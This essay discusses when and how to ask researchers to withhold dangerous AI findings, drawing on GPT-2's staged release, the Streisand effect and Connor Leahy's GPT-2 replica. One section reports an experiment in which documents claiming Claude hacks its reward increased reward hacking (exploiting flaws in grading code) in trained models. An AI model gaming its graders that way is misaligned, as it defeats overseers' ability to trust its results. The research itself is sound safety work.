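A holder and a requester who agree that something should stay private may still disagree about how much. In July 2026 Navaie proposed a four-level "disclosure ladder" for research on AI safety and alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave acceptably by human standards:

- **L0, public:** the holder releases the code, the evaluation procedure, the overall results, a summary of what remains uncertain, and the data as far as the law allows.
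- **L1, public with redactions:** the holder publishes but removes sensitive prompts, weights or attack details, and records the reason.
- **L2, controlled access:** the holder shares sensitive material with vetted outsiders who want to replicate the work or test it for weaknesses.
- **L3, delayed release:** the holder announces now that the material exists and why it is restricted, and releases it once the risk has fallen or protections are in place.

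The ladder separates evidence for a claim from the capability that the evidence might reveal. Navaie compares this with medicine, where drug companies publish their trial protocols and data on side effects but not the recipe for the drug. The comparison works well for claims that a system is safe, but less well for a new attack or training method, where the recipe may be the finding.

The levels are not strictly ordered from open to closed, because material at L3 eventually reaches everyone, while material at L2 may never leave a small group. The ladder also has no level for permanent non-publication, and even at L3 the holder must announce that the material exists. It is therefore of little use for idea hazards.

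Navaie would also have a committee decide on each restriction, made up of the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no part in the study, and an outside expert. They would record who could misuse the material and how, how likely and severe the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, which level applies, and when to review the decision. If the record lacks any of these, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. Critics could appeal to a new committee, at least half of whose members had no part in the original decision.

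Few university groups could assemble such a committee for every worrying paper, and Navaie's procedure is still only a proposal. But a requester can use the list without a committee. A message that covers all five points gives the holder something to accept, reject or correct. Simply calling the paper dangerous can lead to an argument about what "dangerous" means.

Under this procedure, the committee would publish a log entry listing its members' names and the kinds of material the holder has withheld, at which level and until when. Outsiders could then challenge bad decisions, but everyone would also learn that there is a finding somebody considers too dangerous to release.

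### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model it had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. GPT-2 wrote far more coherent passages than earlier models. When staff gave it two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued with a plausible news story that quoted an invented biologist from La Paz.

The model came in four sizes. OpenAI published a technical paper and the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It withheld the three larger versions, the biggest of which had 1.5 billion parameters, as well as the training data and training code.

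OpenAI said it feared that people would use the larger models to write fake news, impersonate others in email, or produce abusive posts automatically. It also admitted it was not sure its decision was right. The company had predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less.

The staff Shevlane interviewed gave further reasons. Some colleagues had wanted to keep the model private until after the American midterm elections of November 2018. Policy staff also wanted to set a precedent while the stakes were still fairly low, because they expected later models to be more dangerous. In January 2019, a Google team mentioned that its research might lead to systems that wrote long, realistic articles. OpenAI's staff wanted to shape the discussion before other laboratories released similar models in the usual way.

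At first the company promised only to discuss its strategy again within six months. In May it said it would release the larger models gradually, which gave researchers and the public time to study each one. Meanwhile, other groups were building similar models.

| 2019 | OpenAI released | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| February | The 124-million-parameter model and a paper | |
| May | The 355-million model and sample texts from all four models | The Grover team published its smaller models and shared the largest by email |
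| August | The 774-million model and a first report | Two Brown University students published a 1.5-billion-parameter replica; the chip maker NVIDIA published code for training an even larger model, but not the model |
| September | | The Grover team published its largest model; Salesforce published CTRL |
| November | The 1.5-billion model and a final report | |

Hugging Face, which built chatbots at the time, said it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 followed the same schedule even though it thought people were exaggerating the fake-news risk. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that NVIDIA had kept its model private to avoid bad press.

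The companies that waited had more to lose from a controversy than the two Brown students did. The students had wanted to study GPT-2 itself but could not get access to it from OpenAI. They built their replica with about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google. One of them said they had wasted most of it and that a patient person could have done the job for under $10,000. Google's team had a commercial reason to help, since papers about large models advertised Google's specialised chips, but the team asked the students to publish quietly because an earlier attempt to copy GPT-2 had drawn too much attention.

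Many AI researchers dismissed OpenAI's announcement as a publicity stunt. The company had briefed a few journalists in advance, and some researchers complained that reporters could try the model before scientists could. OpenAI was also moving away from its non-profit status and needed investors. One critic mocked OpenAI for calling GPT-2 dangerous when it had only narrowly beaten the previous best score on a standard test. Another thought that OpenAI was right to withhold the model but wrong to tell the press about it first.

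Shevlane suggests that OpenAI could hardly have avoided the charge of seeking publicity. A laboratory that warns of a powerful new capability is also claiming credit for creating it, and researchers who already think companies take too much credit will notice the boast first. The interviews partly support the charge, since OpenAI's staff did want attention, but they said they wanted it for the question of what AI researchers should publish. Neither their account nor the timing of the company's fundraising shows which motive mattered more.

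In OpenAI's own assessment, Solaiman and colleagues reported minimal evidence of misuse and said that the nine months had given researchers time to study the risks and the public time to adapt. They conceded that secrecy alone could no longer protect the larger model, since motivated people could rebuild it from what OpenAI had already described and released. They mainly monitored public discussions, and acknowledged that they could have missed misuse by governments and sophisticated criminals. A senior employee told Shevlane that OpenAI released the last version partly because of the number of similar models already available.

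Shevlane called the staged release a partial success. He estimated that it took about four to seven months before a malicious person could have downloaded a model comparable to the largest GPT-2. He concluded that too many groups could afford to copy the model, and that OpenAI would have done better to give more researchers a way to study it. It is harder to say whether the delay prevented any harm, because OpenAI found little sign that anyone was trying to cause it.

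### How announced secrecy draws attention

OpenAI's announcement created an attention hazard. Its staff monitored forums where people organised disinformation and harassment, and found some discussion of misusing GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues believed the media coverage had prompted it. The discussion had died down by mid-May, and the participants seemed to have little technical skill, so the damage was probably small. The same coverage of a finding that unskilled people could use might have done much more harm.

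The announcement also made copying GPT-2 more attractive. A student who rebuilt it told Shevlane that the mystery around the model was part of the appeal. A public claim that a model is dangerous also gives established academics a question to write a paper about. The Grover team began its project in April 2019, two months after OpenAI's announcement, and finished it by the end of May.

Publicity helped OpenAI as well. Without it, Hugging Face and AI21 would have had no schedule to follow. Over the next year, Google withheld a chatbot and Microsoft withheld a 17-billion-parameter language model. According to Shevlane, both companies did so quietly and because of the risks. One of OpenAI's senior employees thought the publicity around GPT-2 had made companies more worried about bad press. He had an interest in that explanation, and the companies' researchers did not give Shevlane interviews,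 but it fits how several firms behaved.

These effects came from different parts of the announcement. Other laboratories could cooperate only if they knew what OpenAI was withholding and for how long. Cooperation did not require briefing journalists in advance, which annoyed researchers and probably helped spread the news to the forums. A laboratory that withholds a result and wants others to cooperate could write directly to the few groups able to produce the same result and put a short note about the missing material in the paper.

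A requester can therefore ask the holder both to omit something and to describe the omission with restraint. Colleagues can learn what they need to know from "We have left out the attack code and will review this in March." They learn much less from "This discovery is too dangerous to release", which is also far more likely to become a headline. The holder should also say how legitimate researchers can apply for access, since some people rebuilt GPT-2 after failing to get it from OpenAI.

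For most findings, a dull public note that something was left out is better than saying nothing. Silence would attract even less notice, but readers could mistake an incomplete paper for a complete one, and nobody outside could challenge an unnecessary restriction. Complete silence makes sense mainly when it is dangerous for people to know that the result exists.

### Restricted releases in 2026

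Anthropic's decision to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations could be interpreted in the same two ways as the release of GPT-2. The company made the decision without an outside request. News of the release and claims about the model's skill at finding security flaws reached readers as far away as Ukraine.

On the cautious reading, Anthropic gave defenders a head start on browser flaws, which software makers can repair. That is a stronger case than OpenAI had in 2019, when nobody had a comparable fix for fake news. On the marketing reading, a company that calls its model too dangerous for ordinary customers is also advertising how good the model is. Bloomberg also reported that Anthropic was short of computing power, so it may have been unable to serve everyone anyway.

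All three could be true, and outsiders cannot tell from the announcement alone which was the main reason. Later behaviour would give them more evidence. If the main reason was caution, they should expect the selected organisations to repair flaws during the restricted period, and Anthropic to justify any wider release by citing those repairs or new safeguards. If it was computing power, access should widen when the company has more of it, whether or not the flaws have been fixed.

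OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models are a different case, because the Trump administration had asked the company to limit them. OpenAI complained about the restriction rather than boasting of it, which makes the marketing explanation less convincing. The publicity may still have helped OpenAI, because readers could infer that officials took the models' abilities seriously.

Curious outsiders are less able to get around these restrictions than they were with GPT-2. Two students with free computing could copy a 2019 language model, but they could not train a rival to a leading model of 2026. A written finding is usually much easier to reproduce than either model. If a small university group announces that it has withheld a clever method, many readers may be able to work it out for themselves, and they learn from the announcement that it is worth trying.

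## Estimating the attention a request will draw

A request to withhold a finding spreads it only if somebody besides the holder hears of the request, becomes curious enough to look for the finding, and then obtains it or learns enough to work it out. For harm to follow, that person must also be able to use the finding. Thousands of people can argue about a request without learning anything dangerous if the paper isn't online and nobody describes its contents.

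The Streisand effect is named after the singer Barbra Streisand, who in February 2003 sued a photographer and a website that sold his pictures because his photographs of the Californian coast included her house in Malibu. She demanded $50 million, and a court dismissed the case that December. According to Jansen and Martin (2015), in *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire*, the photograph had six downloads before the lawsuit, two of them by her own lawyers. Within a month of the publicity, it had more than 420,000.

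A polite email to a doctoral student is a long way from a $50 million lawsuit, but the two have some things in common.

### Why suppression attracts notice

People enjoy reading about conflict, whatever the subject. In 2002 Bridgeport Hospital in Connecticut sued Phillip Bonaffini for speaking to a newspaper after he had signed a confidentiality agreement. His wife had died of an infection she caught at the hospital during heart surgery. National media covered the lawsuit at once, and the hospital soon dropped it. Readers with no interest in hospital infections could still follow a story about a hospital suing a widower.

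Suppression also suggests that the information is valuable, since people rarely work hard to hide something worthless. In 2009 the commodity trader Trafigura obtained a court order that stopped the Guardian from reporting a question in the British parliament, and even from revealing that the order existed. The newspaper announced only that it could not report a parliamentary question. Twitter users identified the question, the politician and the company overnight. Although the announcement included none of those facts, readers could infer from it that there was something to find and roughly where to look.

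Finally, suppression angers people, which makes them more likely to share a story, and some will seek out the information because somebody tried to stop them. A Scottish council provoked this reaction in 2012 when it banned a nine-year-old, Martha Payne, from photographing her school lunches for her blog. The council reversed the ban after national criticism. But the blog had already received three million visits in two months, so the ban probably damaged the council's reputation more than it spread the photographs. A requester should assess these two effects separately, because a request may embarrass the requester without making the finding better known.

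A polite request coerces nobody, so it avoids most of the offence and some of the drama of a lawsuit. It still signals that the result is valuable, and the signal may even be stronger. The public learned nothing from Streisand's lawsuit about whether the photograph was any good, but when a respected AI researcher asks a colleague to hold back a training method, other researchers learn that somebody who understands the subject thinks the method works.

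### When a request looks like censorship

Jansen and Martin identified five tactics that powerful people use to limit public outrage at their censorship. People who ask researchers to withhold results can do similar things without meaning to, though most would never think of themselves as censors.

| Tactic | What a censor does | How a request can resemble it |
|---|---|---|
| Cover-up | Hides the fact that anyone suppressed anything | The requester asks the holder never to mention the request |
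| Devaluation | Discredits the target | The message calls the holder reckless or naive |
| Reinterpretation | Lies, plays down the consequences, blames others or uses kinder words | A company presents worry about its reputation as worry about safety |
| Official channels | Sends complaints to a body that gives an appearance of justice | The requester offers a review by a committee that has already made up its mind |
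| Intimidation and rewards | Threatens people or buys their silence | The requester copies in the holder's employer, or mentions a job |

Each tactic has a countermeasure. The target can expose the censorship, show that the suppressed work is valuable, explain why the suppression is unjust, appeal to the public rather than to officials, and refuse to give in to threats or bribes. A researcher with a blog can do most of this in one post by publishing the email, linking to the paper and calling the request censorship. An email without threats or insults gives the researcher much less material for such a post.

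Pressure that works in secret can backfire once it becomes public. Jansen and Martin thought the demand for $50 million might have frightened the photographer into giving in if nobody had reported the case. Once people heard about it, the size of the demand made them angrier.

The framework is better at explaining a backfire than predicting one. Jansen and Martin illustrated it with cases they picked, many involving governments or large companies. They did not test whether attempts that used more of the tactics drew less attention.

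### What researchers have measured

The best measurements concern books. From 2021, American school districts and public libraries removed growing numbers of titles, many of them about race, gender or sexuality. Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Book Bans in American Libraries*, studied lending records from 38 states between January 2021 and June 2022. Libraries banned different titles at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in lending after a title's first ban with the change for 349 other books. These books covered different subjects but had similar lending rates before the bans.

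Lending of the 25 most frequently banned titles rose by about 12% relative to the comparison books over the following six months. It also rose by about 11% in states that had banned nothing. The researchers found no clear effect for the rest of the 468 banned titles in the sample. Each additional ban of a title added about 2% to its lending, so a single ban made almost no difference.

The increase came from titles that people could have overlooked. Lending rose by roughly a quarter for books by authors who had published little, but hardly changed for those by more experienced authors. A similar gap separated titles that were prominent on Twitter after a ban from those that were not. The attention did not extend to other books by the same authors or to books on similar subjects.

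If the same pattern held for AI papers, a public call about an unknown student's preprint would attract more new readers than one about a famous laboratory's paper. But a curious reader can still easily get a banned book from a shop or another library, so the comparison suits a paper already online much better than an unpublished draft. The researchers also could not see lending at the libraries that removed a book, where it may well have fallen.

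Other evidence from the same period suggests that the campaign against these books also kept some out of school libraries without drawing much attention. Education Week (2023) reported on a study of 65 books with LGBTQ characters that came out in the summer of 2022. School libraries in districts that had faced a book challenge during the previous school year were 55% less likely to have acquired one of them. These districts may have differed in other ways, such as their politics, so the challenges may not explain the whole gap. Still, the challenges could have made a few titles popular while discouraging librarians from buying many others, and newspapers are unlikely to report on a library's decision not to order a book.

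A study of Chinese internet users found a different kind of backfire. On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram. In a sample of posts tagged with locations in mainland China, the average number of people posting each day fell from 6,368 before the block to 3,376 after it, so the block did not make Instagram more popular.

However, about half of the users stayed by using a virtual private network (VPN), which gets around the block. One VPN app climbed from 1,229th to sixth place in China's iPhone download rankings overnight. People who had installed a VPN to look at photographs could also reach everything else the government had blocked. New Twitter accounts from mainland China rose by more than 600% that day, and blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages about politics drew many more readers.

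The researchers expected this effect mainly when a block is sudden, when people have no good substitute for what they lost, and when they are unlikely to face punishment for getting around it. Some requests about AI research meet all three conditions. If a laboratory agrees to take down code that hundreds of people use every week, those people will look for copies, and may find other material on the sites that host them. This doesn't apply to code that nobody has used yet.

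Most people do not look for forbidden information merely because they can. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave people in China access to an uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone did not lead them to read politically sensitive material. When the researchers temporarily encouraged them to read it, they read more, and they continued after the encouragement ended. A public request could similarly give people a reason to open a paper that was already available.

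Some evidence also comes from links that Google had removed from its search results. When these links reappeared in public, they did not attract a surge of visitors on average, although a few did.

None of these studies concerns a polite request to a scientist, and they measure what people read or visited rather than what they did with the information. The direction of the effects is more useful than their size to someone planning a request, because a 12% rise in library lending is a poor guide to how many engineers would try out a training method.

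### The cases nobody hears about

Articles about the Streisand effect tend to repeat the same ten or so examples. Nobody knows how many attempts at suppression those examples came from, because people seldom hear about an attempt that worked. If there were a hundred attempts, about one in ten backfired, but if there were a million, a requester could almost ignore the risk.

Jansen and Martin called this the lack of a control group, and compared it to studying only successful companies to learn what makes a business succeed. They believed that the powerful side usually wins. Schools and employers, for example, routinely ban activities without any public reaction. Google receives a vast number of takedown requests, and hardly any turn into a scandal.

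To correct for this, Jansen and Martin looked for suppression that had not backfired, at least at first. One of their examples is Echelon, a secret surveillance system run by the United States and four allies. Investigators in Britain uncovered parts of it in the 1970s and 1980s, and Nicky Hager, a New Zealander, published a detailed book about it in 1996. People who studied surveillance knew about it, but most of the public did not until Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. Jansen and Martin could still find only secrets that eventually came out.

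Successful requests to withhold AI research results are probably especially hard to see. The researcher who agrees to hold back a dangerous result and the person who asked both have a good reason not to mention it, since announcing the agreement would draw attention to the result. The known cases are therefore mostly those in which somebody wanted publicity or the arrangement broke down.

A request can also fail without backfiring. The researcher reads the email, disagrees, publishes on the planned date and never mentions the request. The finding is then no better known than it would have been otherwise. This may be the most common result, but people who know only the famous cases tend to overlook it.

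The missing cases do not all make requests look safer, however. Journalists also miss backfires that happen inside a small professional community.

### When a small audience is enough

Maldives Scuba Diving once sued the owners of a popular diving forum, where users had claimed that its equipment was unsafe. The case never became national news, but divers talked about it a great deal, and many learned that the company had recently changed its name. Their attention was enough to harm the company, which had little reason to care what people who never dive thought of it.

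The same thing can happen with a capability finding. The people best placed to use a new training method work at a limited number of companies and universities, read the same preprints, attend the same conferences and follow each other online. A request can reach many of them through a forum thread or a laboratory's internal chat, even if no newspaper mentions it.

Suppose a newspaper story about a request reaches 400,000 readers, and one in 10,000 of them could use the finding. That is 40 people. A discussion among 200 specialists, one in four of whom could use it, reaches 50. Someone who compared only the audience sizes would think the newspaper story was 2,000 times worse.

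Specialists may already have seen the paper. If it is on a public server, a request adds little to what they could find without it. The request can still change what they read, because a researcher who skims a long list of new titles every morning is likely to stop at one that someone asked to have withheld.

A general audience matters more when people could misuse a finding without special skill. A newspaper story is then a real danger, because it may reach people who would never read a technical paper. The requester should therefore first ask who could misuse the finding, then estimate how many of those people will hear of the request.

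### The al-Qaeda memo

A message from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, is the best-known evidence that a public warning can create an attention hazard. He sent it to Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee, on 15 April 1999, after reading a book about biological and chemical weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reproduces part of the message. Despite the danger of these weapons, Zawahiri wrote, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". His enemies, he explained, had kept saying how worried they were that anyone could make such weapons easily.

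The text comes from a computer that Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, bought in Kabul in late 2001. His laptop had been smashed while he was covering the war, and he paid $1,100 for two replacements (ArtsJournal, 2004). Both came from an al-Qaeda office, and Zawahiri had apparently been the main user of one. Cullison quoted the message in "Inside al-Qaeda's Hard Drive" (Atlantic Monthly, September 2004), where the Combating Terrorism Center found it.

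There is reasonable support for the message's origin. According to the Taipei Times (2002), a US intelligence official confirmed that al-Qaeda had apparently used the computer. Early coverage was a little more careful about who wrote the message. Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*, which summarised the Wall Street Journal's first story, described the message as "apparently" by Zawahiri.

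If the message is genuine, a senior terrorist privately told a colleague that his enemies' warnings had drawn his attention to these weapons. He had little obvious reason to invent that. He also attached a list of published books and articles for somebody to obtain, so the warnings had led him to material that was already public, which is what Bostrom meant by an attention hazard.

The claim that the group "only" learned of the weapons this way is harder to believe. Al-Qaeda's formal structure, which dates from the early 1990s, included a committee on weapons of mass destruction. Former CIA director George Tenet traced the group's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas. Harmouch (2026) attributes the programme to a longstanding ambition and notes that bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. According to Harvard's Belfer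 Center, Zawahiri's anthrax project ran alongside an effort to get nuclear weapons and was probably meant to achieve the same effect. The warnings more likely steered an existing ambition towards a particular kind of weapon.

Zawahiri did not say which warnings he meant. The Combating Terrorism Center suggests he meant a television interview from November 1997 in which William Cohen, the US defence secretary, held up a bag of sugar and said the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, could kill half the population. Somebody allegedly found a photograph of this scene in Afghanistan, but that is weak evidence for a link.

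The programme started with a budget of a few thousand dollars, and the first scientist the group recruited could not get what he needed. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000, and the American-led invasion forced the group to abandon its laboratory the following year. The group had become interested and found some of the literature, but it lacked the skill to use it.

The message is also evidence about alarming broadcasts rather than withholding requests. Cohen was telling a mass audience how terrible a weapon would be, not asking a scientist to keep something back, and the warnings Zawahiri remembered were about how easy such weapons were to make. Publicly announcing that "anyone could do this at home" repeats that mistake, but publicly asking for an appendix to be delayed until June does not.

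We also cannot conclude from Zawahiri's one message that the warnings did more harm than good. They may have persuaded officials to prepare, which he could not have known. Other violent groups may have heard the same warnings and ignored them, and they would have had no reason to write a memo about it.

### Text that language models read

AI companies train language models partly on text from the public internet, so a model may also learn from public discussion of a danger. In early 2025 Anthropic's alignment science team published an experiment on this, using the example of reward hacking. A model hacks its reward when it exploits a weakness in how people grade a task to get a good score without doing the task properly.

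The researchers trained models of five sizes on invented documents. One set claimed that Claude, Anthropic's model, often hacks its reward, and another claimed that it never does. Both sets contained general statements of this kind, with no instructions or examples to copy. The researchers then tested whether each model would mislead a user in a writing task, flatter a user's political views, or exploit flaws in the code that graded its work.

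In the largest model, documents claiming that Claude hacks its reward roughly doubled the rate of reward hacking. The share of cases in which the model reasoned about how to get a reward also rose, from under 1% to a high single-digit percentage. Documents claiming the opposite reduced reward hacking. What people write about AI systems can therefore influence how those systems behave, at least under conditions the researchers described as close to a worst case.

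Producing this effect took a lot of text. The larger set of documents contained about 112 million words, and most of the change had appeared after the first 44 million or so, equal to almost 9,000 essays of 5,000 words each, all making the same point. Anthropic's usual later training, which rewards a model for being helpful, honest and harmless, then reversed the whole increase, within the margin of error.

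A single public call is only a few hundred words long, so this experiment gives no reason to fear that the call would change a model's behaviour. A long campaign about one kind of AI misbehaviour could matter more, especially if thousands of people repeated the same alarming claim and developers did nothing about it in later training. But nobody knows how much text it would take to change a model's behaviour in a realistic training set, where the claim would be mixed with everything else on the internet.

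The experiment also measured whether a model becomes more inclined to do something, not whether it learns how. A detailed description of a new attack might be dangerous in a much smaller quantity. That is a reason to be more careful with descriptions of AI threats that are new, hard to think of and very severe than with descriptions of threats people have discussed for years.

One way to reduce the risk is to show a discussion only to people who have logged in. A contributor to the software behind LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites for discussing AI safety, considered adding this option. It would keep most automated collectors away while letting researchers argue about the idea. Moving the discussion into private messages would protect the text better but exclude independent researchers who might have found a solution.

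AI search engines are a more immediate concern because they can find a public page without being trained on it. The test with an invented concept showed that they may cite a page within days. Publishing a call about a paper may therefore soon lead a chatbot to mention the paper to users who ask about the subject, perhaps with a link.

### Features that raise or lower attention

No formula can turn these findings into a forecast, but a requester can at least judge whether a particular request is likely to draw more or less attention than most. The following features tend to raise it:

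- **The holder enjoys a public argument or has a large following.** The holder's reaction probably matters more than anything else, because few outsiders will hear of a request that the holder quietly accepts or ignores.
- **The two sides are badly matched.** A large company that writes to a student looks like a bully. A student who writes to a large company faces the opposite problem, since the company can easily publicise the request if that suits it.
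- **The requester is a known expert or a competitor.** Other specialists will treat the request as a favourable review.
- **The paper is online but obscure.** Curious readers need only the title, and most of them would not have come across it otherwise.
- **Many people make the same request.** An open letter with a thousand signatures gives a thousand people a reason to mention the paper to their colleagues.
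- **The request would suddenly remove something people use.** They will notice that it has gone and start looking for a copy.

Other features tend to lower it:

- **Few people know that the result exists.** If the holder has not yet told anyone outside the team, there may be nobody to become curious.
- **The paper is already famous.** The request may still embarrass the requester, but it will not bring the paper many new readers.
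- **The requester asks everyone the same thing.** If a funder asks about misuse before every publication, outsiders learn nothing from the fact that it asked about this one. This works less well for an organisation with a reputation for secrecy, because people may start to wonder what it is hiding in general.
- **The request is small and has an end date.** "Please wait three weeks" makes a dull story, and by the time anyone has written it the three weeks may be over.
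- **The message does not explain the danger in detail.** The holder already knows what is in the paper, so a reference to "the method in section 4" is enough, and it tells an outsider very little if the message leaks.

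## Asking in private

A private request usually draws less attention than any other kind, because at first only the requester and whoever holds the results know about it. If it fails, the requester can still approach a journal or the press, but someone who starts with a public request can't make it private later.

### Making the request

The requester should first check that the team has the finding. A rumour of a breakthrough may come from a half-finished experiment, and a detailed warning could then give the team an idea it hadn't had. The physicist Leo Szilard took this risk in February 1939, when he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that splitting uranium atoms might lead to extremely dangerous bombs. He added that Joliot had perhaps thought of the same thing. Joliot's group was already working on the problem, so the letter told them little that was new. It is safer to begin by asking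 what the team is working on and when it expects to publish.

The requester can also ask what precautions the holder has taken. On one discussion forum, a commenter publicly suggested that an author take down an essay about a possible information hazard, unless the author had discussed it privately with people who were worried. The author replied that they had spoken to a number of people and heard nothing that changed their mind. A private message would have got the same answer without drawing other readers' attention to the essay.

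A friend or respected colleague with nothing to gain is usually the best person to make the request, because a competitor may seem to want an advantage and a funder's request may sound like a threat. If several people are worried, one of them should write for all, because ten separate emails feel like a campaign and any of the senders might tell someone else.

The requester should explain who could do harm with the finding and why they can't do it already, but not how they would do it. If the holder wants to discuss details, a call or meeting is safer than a long email. The message should also make a specific proposal, for example:

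> I've read the draft you sent me last week, and I'm worried about the tool in section 4. I think people with no training could use it before the manufacturer has a fix. Would you consider publishing the paper on schedule but holding back the tool until 1 June? I may be wrong about how easy it is to use, so I'd be glad to talk. You're welcome to show this to your co-authors or anyone else whose advice you want.

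The researcher needs time to consult co-authors and perhaps an employer, and will probably resent a demand that arrives the night before a deadline. If the paper is about to appear, the requester can ask for a week to talk rather than an immediate decision.

The requester and the researcher should also agree on who else they may tell, what they will say if a journalist calls, and when the researcher may publish after all. The requester should not ask the researcher to keep the request itself secret, because the researcher may need independent advice.

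### Connor Leahy and GPT-2

The best-documented case in AI began in June 2019, when Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had replicated the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI was still withholding as part of its staged release. He publicly invited people to talk him out of publishing, promising in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019) to release his version on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

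He estimated that he spent about 200 hours on the project, mostly in April and May, and €600 to €800 on cloud computing. Google gave him the much larger amount of computing he needed for training through a free programme for researchers, and did not ask for formal qualifications. He had never worked with Google's specialised chips or with transformers before.

In a companion essay of about 11,000 words, also dated 6 June, Leahy (2019) gave his reasons for wanting to publish. One was that he thought the technology might push people to deal better with misinformation online. He asked anyone who disagreed to contact him, and later wrote that he had read every comment, email and message.

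OpenAI contacted Leahy almost at once. Three of its staff, Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, talked with him for about an hour. They did not accuse him of anything, and he learned that OpenAI had debated its decision much more than its announcement suggested. Clark also told him about the model's possible dangers and how governments and intelligence agencies work. He was grateful for the conversation but still not convinced he should withhold the model.

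Leahy changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He came to think that safety norms mattered more than GPT-2 itself, because somebody would eventually build something truly dangerous and researchers needed to have accepted those norms by then. He also wanted researchers to be able to delay a release without ridicule, even if their worries turned out to be wrong. On 13 June he announced that he would not release the model.

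Leahy still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2, so he could agree to the request without admitting that he had misjudged the danger. A requester who can't persuade a researcher that a result is harmful might therefore appeal to the norm Leahy wanted to protect. But this argument applies equally well to harmless results. If researchers keep withholding work that turns out to be safe, they may stop taking such requests seriously, which would damage the norm.

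Leahy's own model was fairly harmless. In *Addendum* (2019), he compared the two models, with OpenAI's help, on three standard tests of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better.

| Test | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy admitted that he had made beginner's mistakes in his earlier tests, such as letting training and test data mix. He doubted that his copy was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone had been able to download since February. He still thought that someone could use it as a shortcut to a better model and that releasing it would undermine his argument for caution.

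He had also published much of what a capable person needed to repeat the work. His announcement linked to the code, instructions for building the training data, and two smaller models, one of which was slightly larger than the biggest model OpenAI had released by then.

Leahy's decision also didn't stop two Brown University students from publishing their own copy of GPT-2 that August. In *OpenGPT-2* they argued that defenders needed large language models to counter the text these models produce. Leahy's restraint probably prevented very little misuse, so the case is better evidence of how to persuade someone to withhold a model than of what such persuasion achieves.

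### Whether Leahy should have written to OpenAI first

In an online discussion soon afterwards, one commenter called Leahy's announcement a "public ultimatum" and said he should have emailed OpenAI privately. The commenter would have waited two or three days for an answer, then warned the company that he would go public if it didn't reply within another two or three.

Another participant replied that OpenAI had failed to change Leahy's mind, and that the decisive conversation happened only because the plan was public. Shlegeris said he would not otherwise have talked to Leahy. The critic answered that Leahy could not have known this in advance and could still have posted publicly after trying in private.

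The critic was right that an email would have delayed Leahy by only a few days. But it would have reached only OpenAI, whose arguments did not persuade him. Leahy was an unknown student with no easy way to discover that he should talk to Shlegeris, who could easily find him once the plan was public. Someone planning a private request can make up for this by suggesting two or three people with different views whom the researcher might consult.

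A third participant saw another benefit in the public announcement, which was that undecided readers who sympathised with Leahy might follow him when he changed sides and so help establish the norm. The critic thought planning for this would be deceptive, then withdrew that word as too harsh, but still believed it would make cooperation harder.

People also disagreed about why Leahy changed his mind. One commenter thought the respect he received had mattered at least as much as the arguments. Leahy had written that he expected a hostile world and was surprised that people at OpenAI and MIRI wanted to talk to him. The commenter suspected that Leahy would have released the model out of spite if strangers had made the same arguments with insults. Discovering that the model was weak must also have been embarrassing, and a principled essay about withholding it was a more dignified way to end the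 project.

Leahy's defender replied that if Leahy had mainly wanted recognition, one would expect an hour with friendly, prominent people at OpenAI to have changed his decision, and it had not. Leahy had also answered critics who were plainly rude to him. However, the defender had formed a view of the case before learning how weak the copy was, and conceded that its weakness made release less attractive. Leahy agreed in a comment that withholding the model was largely symbolic.

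Nobody can separate these motives using Leahy's own account, and a requester doesn't really need to. Respect probably made him willing to listen, but OpenAI's staff were also respectful and did not persuade him. Persuading him also took a new argument, and it helped that he had little to lose by then.

### Leo Szilard and nuclear fission

Szilard's campaign to keep nuclear research secret is an analogy from physics, though the stakes were far higher and many more people had the results. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart reconstructed it from letters and interviews. Szilard had worried since the early 1930s that physicists might find a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits causes others to split. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves.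 Leading British physicists thought the reaction was unworkable and disliked secrecy. They also suspected that he wanted money, because he had patented his ideas.

The discovery that uranium atoms could split made the danger more plausible. In January 1939 Szilard, by then a refugee in New York, asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to tell Enrico Fermi that such work should stay secret. Szilard recalled in his reminiscences, a chapter of *The Intellectual Migration*, that Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi explained that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it.

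Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean preparing for it. In many disagreements about withholding AI results, two researchers likewise accept the same estimate of a danger but disagree about what to do.

In his February letter to Joliot, Szilard said he might send a cable if physicists in America decided to act. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, about his own uranium research and a refugee who needed help, but did not mention secrecy. Joliot's group never answered Szilard. When weeks passed without a cable, they assumed he had dropped the idea, and in March they published evidence that a chain reaction might be possible.

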